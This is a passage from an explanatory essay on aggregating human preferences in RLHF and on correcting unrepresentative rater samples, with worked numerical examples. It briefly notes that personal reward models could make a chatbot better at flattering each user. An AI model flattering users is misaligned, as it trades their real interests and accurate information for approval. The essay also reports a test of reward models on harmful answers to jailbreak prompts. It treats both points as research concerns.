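| 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The newer limit is lower only when β is above about 3.8. Alipour and Goyal studied voters who rank all the candidates, but the Borda count depends only on the share of voters who prefer each candidate to each of the others. The limit should therefore also hold for pairwise comparisons if raters see every pair equally often.

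These limits are finite only because people make mistakes. If voters always rank candidates in order of utility, as the older theory assumes, the Borda count can do arbitrarily badly.

Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, matches the minimum exactly. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose how often to give each answer, and a player wins when a random rater prefers that player's answer. The model learns a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. This gives a better guarantee than RLHF, but it doesn't recover the lost information. In the 60–40 example at β = 20, A wins 53 per cent of comparisons, so Nash learning would choose A too.

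RLHF can do much worse when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they normally do. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. Almost everyone gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, but one person in a thousand gets 1 from B and nothing from the others. If C appears 2,000 times as often as each of the others, raters nearly always compare A or B with C, and both nearly always lose. Helped by its few enthusiasts, B wins 0.10 per cent of its comparisons with C, while A wins 0.06 per cent, so B ends up with a higher score than A.

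If the original model almost never gives answer C, and training can't move it far enough to change that, the only real choice is between A and B. RLHF will favour B, whose average utility is 0.001, over A, whose average utility is 0.1. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. They also find that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the other. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases.

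These results limit what RLHF can guarantee, but they don't show how much welfare it usually loses. The exponential loss arises only when raters compare answers very different from those the original model tends to give. In the standard procedure, raters compare that model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They point out a similar risk for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' choices between two anonymous answers. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model and shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its top model may not be the most useful to the average user.

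### Keeping the spread of judgments

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but the reward model doesn't receive as input. A rater's income is hidden context in the Pell Grant example. The question a rater answered is also hidden context if a developer mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version of the reward model produces an average and a standard deviation, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The researchers train the model so that a score drawn at random from the chosen answer's range is likely to be higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's. The developer can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the answer, or that their judgments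 may depend on which question they were asked.

They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harm. Reward models could initially predict from the prompt which criterion the workers had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other criterion. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

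| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low end" is the first percentile of an answer's range of possible scores, so an answer scores well only if nearly all of that range is high. Compared with the standard model, using the low end roughly halved the preference for harmful answers and reduced accuracy about helpfulness by two points. The benefit came from using the low end, since the same model did worse than the standard one when it used the average.

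The ranges also showed when the two kinds of data had been mixed. In the version that used an average and a standard deviation, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The test was limited because the researchers created much of the conflict themselves and tested the reward models on prepared answers rather than using them to train a chatbot.

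Keeping the spread protects people from answers that look good on average but are terrible by some standard. But a cautious system may reject an answer that helps most people because a few dislike it, and developers have to decide how cautious to make it. Because the ranges still come from comparisons, the method also can't distinguish the population that gains 3 or loses 1 from the one that gains 1 or loses 3.

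### Putting the worst-off group first

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters and training the language model to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. The groups needn't be known in advance. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

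To show why one reward model may not be enough, they simulated two groups of users with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 per cent of its choices but only 42 per cent of the smaller group's, which is worse than random guessing.

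The researchers next trained chatbots for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model. The percentages below are the chatbots' win rates, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, lowest group first | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

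The separate reward models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the gains are 1.4 and 4.3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so one prompt could change a win rate by about two points, and no people judged the results.

The method protects people whom a majority would otherwise outvote. In the 60–40 example, if we know the utilities, it chooses B because the worse-off group gets 0.5 from B and nothing from A. But it can also make most people much worse off to help a few slightly. Suppose one answer gives 99 per cent of people a utility of 0.9 and the rest 0.20, while another gives everyone 0.21. The method chooses the second, which helps one person in a hundred by 0.01 but lowers the average from 0.89 to 0.21.

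A small group's preferences are also hard to learn. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. When the minority made up less than about 20 per cent of raters, the method served it poorly. The margin of error for a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the margin for a group with 100 comparisons is about ten times as wide as for a group with 10,000.

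A reward model can combine groups that disagree by learning some features of good answers from all raters and only the weight of each feature separately for each group. For instance, people who want short reviews and people who want positive ones may both dislike reviews that make no sense, and the smaller group's model can learn this from the larger group's choices. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this method raised win rates by up to 20 per cent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

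The shared features protect small groups from errors caused by too little data. But Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer already knows who belongs to which group, or has sorted them by their choices. The approach should also help less when a minority cares about something that hardly affects anyone else's choices, because the shared data will contain little information about it.

### A reward model for each person

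A developer could avoid choosing between A and B by giving each person the answer she prefers. In the 60–40 example, this would raise the average utility to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.76. The larger group would be better off than if everyone got B, and nobody would be worse off.

The difficulty is learning what each person prefers from a few choices. Gölz and colleagues mention a method by Sriyash Poddar and others that infers a hidden profile of each user from her comparisons. Another, by Daiwei Chen and others, places people in a shared space of preferences to adapt to a new user after a few examples. An average of other people's opinions may still be the better guide to a newcomer's preferences, as with the people who had rated only a few jokes.

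Personal reward models protect unusual tastes, but they can also make a chatbot better at flattering each user, and a user's profile could reveal private information. Some decisions also affect other people. When a user asks for help writing an insulting message about a neighbour, giving her the answer she prefers ignores the neighbour's interests.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

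To promote overall welfare, a method that chooses one answer for people with conflicting interests must weigh one person's welfare against another's. Averaging welfare requires a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone. Finding the worst-off group also requires a common zero, because we have to compare how well off people are. Personal reward models avoid this problem only when each person's answer affects nobody else.

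Bradley–Terry scores fitted to different groups have no common zero and may not share a unit. If a developer fits separate scores to the two groups in the 60–40 example, with β = 10, the larger group's scores might be 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the smaller group's −5 for A and 5 for B. The lowest score is −5 if the developer chooses A and −0.5 if it chooses B, so Chakraborty and colleagues' rule favours B. If the developer then adds 6 to both of the smaller group's scores, they still fit that group's choices perfectly, but the lowest score becomes 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the rule favours A.

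The unit is uncertain because decisive people get larger gaps between their scores. If Maya and Ana would benefit equally from an answer, but Ana wavers more, the formula treats Maya's preference as stronger. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming everyone has the same β. Their theorems depend on that assumption, but nobody can check it from the choices alone.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins didn't sympathise with the Brahmin, but he thought science could not refute him. On this view, treating people's capacities for happiness as equal is a moral decision rather than a discovery.

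Refusing to make such comparisons limits how we can combine people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a few reasonable-seeming conditions at once. One way to avoid this result is to compare how much different people gain or lose, which Robbins thought we couldn't do.

John Harsanyi, another economist, replied that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position. If two people have similar bodies and upbringings and react in similar ways, we can reasonably assume that similar events affect them similarly. This is how a parent decides which of two crying children to comfort first. The argument is persuasive for simple harms like a burnt hand, but weaker for people with very different lives, because even well-informed judges may fail to imagine those lives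 accurately.

Others adopt a convention, such as setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by claiming enormous feelings, but it can erase real differences in how strongly people feel. If A and B are the only options, each person in the 60–40 example gets 1 from her favourite and 0 from the other. A then averages 0.6 and B 0.4, so the convention gives the same result as majority rule.

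Amartya Sen proposed a middle position in 1970, on which rough comparisons can settle some questions but not others. We don't need an exact scale to say that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. In the 60–40 example, choosing A over B gives each member of the larger group a gain of 0.1 and each member of the smaller group a loss of 1. Averaged over everyone, the gain is 0.06 and the loss is 0.4. B remains better unless we have understated the larger group's gains, relative to the smaller group's losses, by a factor of more than 6.7. If the smaller group lost only 0.2 each, the loss averaged over everyone would be 0.08, and an error of a little over a third would reverse the result.

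## Correcting a narrow or unrepresentative sample of raters

In the 60–40 example, A wins because most raters belong to the group that slightly prefers it. If the developer had recruited 60 per cent of its raters from the other group, B would have won by the same margin, although nobody's preferences had changed. Developers rarely choose the mix on purpose. They hire people who are available online, speak English and will accept the pay. If those people are few, or unlike the people the system affects, the developer may want to correct the result without starting again.

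### How much the choice of raters matters

PRISM, one of the two sets of ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency, records who each rater was. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a site where people sign up for paid studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves in a survey and were then asked to hold six conversations each with language models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

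The researchers recruited samples in Britain and the United States that were meant to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and a partial correction left 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one. The full dataset leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

Kirk and colleagues used the two national samples to simulate a developer's decision. They drew a group of people at random, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and then looked at how everyone else had rated that model. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over. The researchers call the result "welfare", but they measured it by people's ratings and by how often people preferred the chosen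 model to the others they saw. These measures capture approval rather than benefit, and the researchers warn that preferences may not match well-being.

Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from everyone. All-white groups seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. Most Americans are white, so the average mainly reflects white people's ratings, and a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group.

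No group's choice of model could have pleased everyone. People who saw the Americans' most popular model chose it as their favourite only 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance with four answers on the screen. The rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. All 21 models are now out of date, but a developer comparing newer ones could run into the same problem.

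### Giving some raters more weight

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by post-stratification, which means reweighting its groups to match their shares of the population. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, and weight each answer from that group by the result.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. Eighty belong to group one and 20 to group two, but each group makes up half the population.

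| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each rater | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| Prefer A | 70% | 30% |

The raw share who prefer A is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62 per cent. The weighted share is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30, or 50 per cent, so weighting removes the apparent majority for A.

The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on 20 people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, give the usual measure of this loss, the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

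effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5², or 156.25. The effective sample size is 100²/156.25, or 64. The 100 weighted answers are therefore roughly as precise as 64 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 12. If only two of the 100 raters had been in group two, each would have had a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would have been about 8.

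Weighting is worth this loss when the groups disagree substantially. If 52 per cent of group one and 48 per cent of group two preferred A, the raw share would be wrong by only 1.2 points on average. Weighting would remove that error but raise the standard deviation of the estimate from 5.0 to 6.2 points, so the developer would do better not to weight the sample.

Real samples are unbalanced in several ways at once. A developer that wants to correct for age, sex and region can treat each combination, such as women over 70 in Seoul, as its own group, but it needs population figures for every combination and at least one rater in each. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the raters' weights to match the age figures, then the sex figures, then the regions, and repeats the cycle until all three match. The weighted shares of the combinations may still differ somewhat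 from their shares of the population.

### Raters who stand in for people unlike them

Weighting treats the 20 raters from group two as typical of that group. Suppose half of group two prefers A, but only 30 per cent of the 20 who signed up to rate answers online do. The true share in the population is then 60 per cent, and weighting has moved the estimate from 62 per cent, which was close by luck, to 50 per cent, which is ten points too low.

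This is a realistic worry for paid online raters. In PRISM, 84 per cent of participants had already used a language model in late 2023, directly or inside another product, probably a higher share than in the general population. An 80-year-old who does paid studies on Prolific may match other 80-year-olds on every trait in the census and still be far more comfortable with computers. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

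Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample, because the formula divides by the group's share of the sample, which is zero. An analyst can merge the missing group with a similar one, but only by assuming that the two would answer alike. If Sidgwick was right that only a leisured minority had usable opinions about pleasure, reweighting that minority could not have supplied the opinions of people who worked all day to avoid starving. Very small samples have nearly the same problem. Three-quarters of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, so a correction for age would have used about five people to represent everyone aged 35 or over.

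### Copying the labels of under-represented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted post-stratification to training data. Their method, PAIR, calculates a weight for each rater, scales the weights to whole numbers and copies each rater's labels accordingly. Any training program can use the resulting longer list of labels.

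The researchers tested the method on a simulated population so that they would know what a representative panel would have said. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, with 15 labels per tweet. They then invented a population in which half the people were less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive (the tolerant half) and half were more likely (the sensitive half), by 5 to 30 percentage points. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each half. An unbalanced one had six from the tolerant half and three from the sensitive half. In the unbalanced dataset, PAIR gives each label from the tolerant half a weight of 0.75 and each label from the sensitive half a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 makes them 1 and 2, so the method copies every label from the sensitive half once.

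The researchers trained a small language model on each dataset to predict the probability that people would call a tweet offensive, then compared its predictions with the share of real raters who did. The predictions got worse with unbalanced labels as the two halves grew further apart, but with the copied labels they stayed about as accurate as with the balanced ones.

Yet the models differed little when they only had to say whether a tweet was offensive. An unbalanced panel might lower the share of raters who call a tweet offensive from 80 to 70 per cent without changing the majority's answer. A developer that checks only majority verdicts may therefore never notice that its raters are unrepresentative.

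The method did not improve predictions of hate speech across all the tweets, perhaps because only about 17 per cent of the original labels marked a tweet as hate speech. It did seem to help with tweets that closely divided the real raters, where the choice of raters probably matters most.

Copying a label adds no new opinion. Each tweet goes from nine labels to twelve, but the effective sample size is only eight. The simulation was also an easy case, because labels differed systematically only by the raters' group. Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the labels. In practice, a developer may know its raters' ages but not their religion, even when religion is what affects their labels.

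### Choosing raters by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies also start with an unrepresentative pool, because some kinds of people are more likely to volunteer. They therefore draw members by lot within quotas, a procedure called sortition. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried this on 1,394 of the PRISM raters. Their quotas matched American adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

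Many different panels of 145 people would be suitable, so a program assigned each one a probability of being chosen. It chose the lottery that gave the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then did the same for the next least likely, and so on. The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the hard panel, they drew 145 people and trained a language model only on those people's comparisons. For the soft panel, they kept everyone and weighted each rater by her chance of selection, so a rater with a 30 per cent chance counted six times as much as one with a 5 per cent chance. Averaged over all possible draws, a given rater has the same influence under both methods.

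They trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the models with the 75 principles from the public consultation by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Each model answered 40 questions about each principle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the answers five times in different orders.

| Comparison | First model won |
|---|---|
| Soft panel against all PRISM raters | 52.0% |
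| Hard panel against all PRISM raters | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's American sample | 57.6% |

The results suggest that representative raters produce a model closer to the public's stated principles, and the gaps were larger for larger models. But representativeness may not be the whole explanation. If it were, the soft panel should have done about as well as a typical hard panel, since both give raters the same influence on average, but it barely beat the unweighted ratings. The two best models were both trained on small datasets, 5,737 comparisons for the hard panel and 9,541 for PRISM's American sample, while the soft panel and the full set each used 57,750. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training went through each comparison about 20 times for the hard panel and twice for the full set.

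Sana and colleagues checked for this by training the two small-data models for fewer steps, and the order stayed the same. But the main experiment used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Drawing 20 panels with quotas and 20 of the same size without them would show how much of the advantage comes from the quotas.

The hard panel also shows what demographic matching can miss. The researchers matched people to American quotas wherever they lived, so only 56 of the 145 members took part from the United States, with 27 from Britain and the rest from other countries. A married Catholic in her forties from Poland might fill a place meant for an American of the same description, though the two could disagree about guns, health insurance and how frank a chatbot should be.

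### Letting the user choose the jury

Matching the raters to the population gives each group influence in proportion to its size, so a small minority can still lose every vote. MaxMin-RLHF puts the worst-off group first. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) instead ask whoever runs the system to decide openly how much each group should count.

They built their system to moderate online comments, using data from 17,280 people who had rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and 35.9 per cent of the time raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic at all. The system learns to predict how each rater would rate a new comment from its text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to.

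A moderator then chooses the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve people. She might ask for six women and six men, or for four gay jurors whenever a comment is about gay rights. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. It reports the median of those averages, so a bad prediction about a few people should not change the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows the moderator how much the verdict depends on her choice of jurors.

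Eighteen moderators designed their own juries, in which non-white people were represented at 2.9 times their rate in the original data and non-binary people at 31.5 times. These juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror.

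These results show that the choice of jury matters and that the system can represent a chosen jury fairly well. They don't show that the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues give two reasons for giving some groups more seats. The first is that women and Black people are often the targets of online abuse. The second is that gay and transgender people may recognise a transphobic comment that others would miss. The second is about the value of their verdicts as evidence. The first could also mean that people have a claim to decide about abuse directed at them, whether or not they are better at recognising it.

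The jurors do not see the comment or meet, so they cannot change their minds after hearing each other, as real jurors can. A moderator who wants a particular verdict could also keep changing the jury until she gets it. Publishing the jury's composition in advance would help, because others could then object to it.

### When every answer is alike

Even a perfectly representative panel can give a misleading result if the options leave out something the raters care about. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Half the population would like a reply that draws on the writer's faith and half would prefer a secular one, but all four replies offered are secular. The raters will choose whichever is warmer or shorter. Their choices contain no information about whether they prefer a religious reply, so reweighting the raters cannot recover it.

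Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. One reply was a standard answer from a Llama model. The researchers had prepared the other three, usually one at each end of a scale of values and one in between. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from security to self-expression.

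People in every country differed widely. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the models' answers in English fell at the secular and self-expressive end. Only 41 per cent of the participants' preferences fell within that range. The figure is rough, because it leaves out cases where people chose the standard Llama answer and relies on another model, GPT-4o, to classify the answers.

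Asking one model for four separate answers gave little variety. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. When the researchers asked for all four answers at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

The change also affected what models could learn from the choices. Zhang and colleagues took the opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose answers as a person with a particular set of values would. Models trained on choices among PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models, hardly moved towards those values. Models trained on choices among deliberately varied answers from a single model beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

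The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In most earlier datasets, only one person judged each prompt, which hid any disagreement.

The developer still influences the results when the answers are varied, since someone has to decide which differences to include. For example, the replies may range from religious to secular but all be long, in which case people's choices among them won't show who wants a two-sentence reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their two scales don't cover every difference in values.

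### Which population to match

Weights can only correct a sample towards a particular population, which the developer has to specify. Suppose a chatbot advises people about caring for elderly parents. A worried son could get answer A, which is to take away his father's car keys, or answer B, which is to talk to his father first. In the earlier sample of 100, let group one be people under 50 and group two be people over 50.

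| Target population | Under 50 | Prefer A | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the chatbot | 80% | 62% | 100 |
| Adult citizens | 50% | 50% | 64 |
| The elderly parents | 0% | 30% | 20 |

The same answers support A, neither or B. If 80 per cent of the chatbot's users are under 50, the sample was already representative of them. The last row is also the least reliable, because many raters over 50 are in their fifties and looking after their own parents.

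Even "the population" of one country can be defined in several ways. Song and Hong compared a set of a million invented Korean personas with different official figures. The 2024 census counted about 1.9 million adult foreign residents, whom the population register leaves out. In their main comparisons, the largest possible error in any group's share ranged from 0.56 to 1.81 percentage points, depending on the date and on who counted as part of the population. These differences are small, but a chatbot's users could differ much more from a country's citizens.

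If the raters' verdicts serve as evidence, the group they should represent depends on what the developer wants to know. To learn how many users would welcome answer A, the developer should match the sample to its users. To learn how it feels to have to stop driving at 80, it should ask people who have had to, even if they are a small part of the population. A doctor who tests elderly drivers may know more than any of them about the risk of an accident. The developer can weight raters unequally here, because nobody has a right to have their verdict counted as evidence.

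If the verdicts have authority, the developer has to ask who is entitled to decide. Users have a strong claim over how a chatbot talks to them. The father never uses the chatbot and may be wrong about his driving, but he has a claim about the keys because he has to live with the result. Citizens have a claim over general rules, such as whether a chatbot may advise anyone to override a relative's wishes. Knowledge matters much less, since an ill-informed citizen still has a vote.

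Unequal weights are also harder to defend in this role. In the original correction, each rater in group two has four times the influence of a rater in group one, and someone in group one could reasonably object. A panel drawn by lot partly avoids this objection because every member has one vote, although the quotas still give people different chances of joining. Sana and colleagues say that matching demographic quotas is not enough to make a panel democratically legitimate. The PRISM participants, for instance, had agreed to take part in a study, and nobody had asked them to set rules for Americans.

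### Testing a correction

Post-stratification by age makes the weighted sample match the census by age, but the developer still needs to know whether the corrected verdicts match what the target population would say. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to measure this. For each pair of answers, the target is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers the second, and the error is the squared difference between that probability and the prediction.

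Li and colleagues trained language models to predict such probabilities and reduced one model's average squared error from 0.126 to 0.076. But the judgments it had to predict came from Google's Gemini playing different characters, so the result isn't evidence that the model can predict what real people prefer.

A developer could apply the same measure to a new random sample of the target population that it had not used to calculate the weights. It should recruit by post and telephone as well as online, to reach people who never sign up for paid studies. Suppose 58 per cent of the new sample preferred A. The raw figure of 62 per cent would be off by 4 points and the corrected figure of 50 per cent by 8, so the correction would have doubled the error.

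The new sample would have to be large. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, too wide to tell which figure is closer. With 2,400, it is about 2 points. A developer that tests many questions at once can ask fewer people about each, but must then allow for sampling error. If ten people answer each question, even a perfect prediction will have an average squared error of up to 0.025.

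The developer should also check traits it did not weight by. If it weighted by age and sex, it could see whether the corrected figures match the answers of religious people, people in poor health and people who had never used a chatbot. Large errors for any of these groups would show that its raters differed from other people of the same age and sex.

Finally, it could train one model on the corrected ratings and one on the original ratings, and let members of the new sample use both without knowing which was which. Sana and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for this step, which may have biases of its own. If people preferred the corrected model, that would show the correction had worked for their preferences. Finding out whether it also left them better off would take a long randomised trial, with separate results for the groups missing from the original sample of raters.
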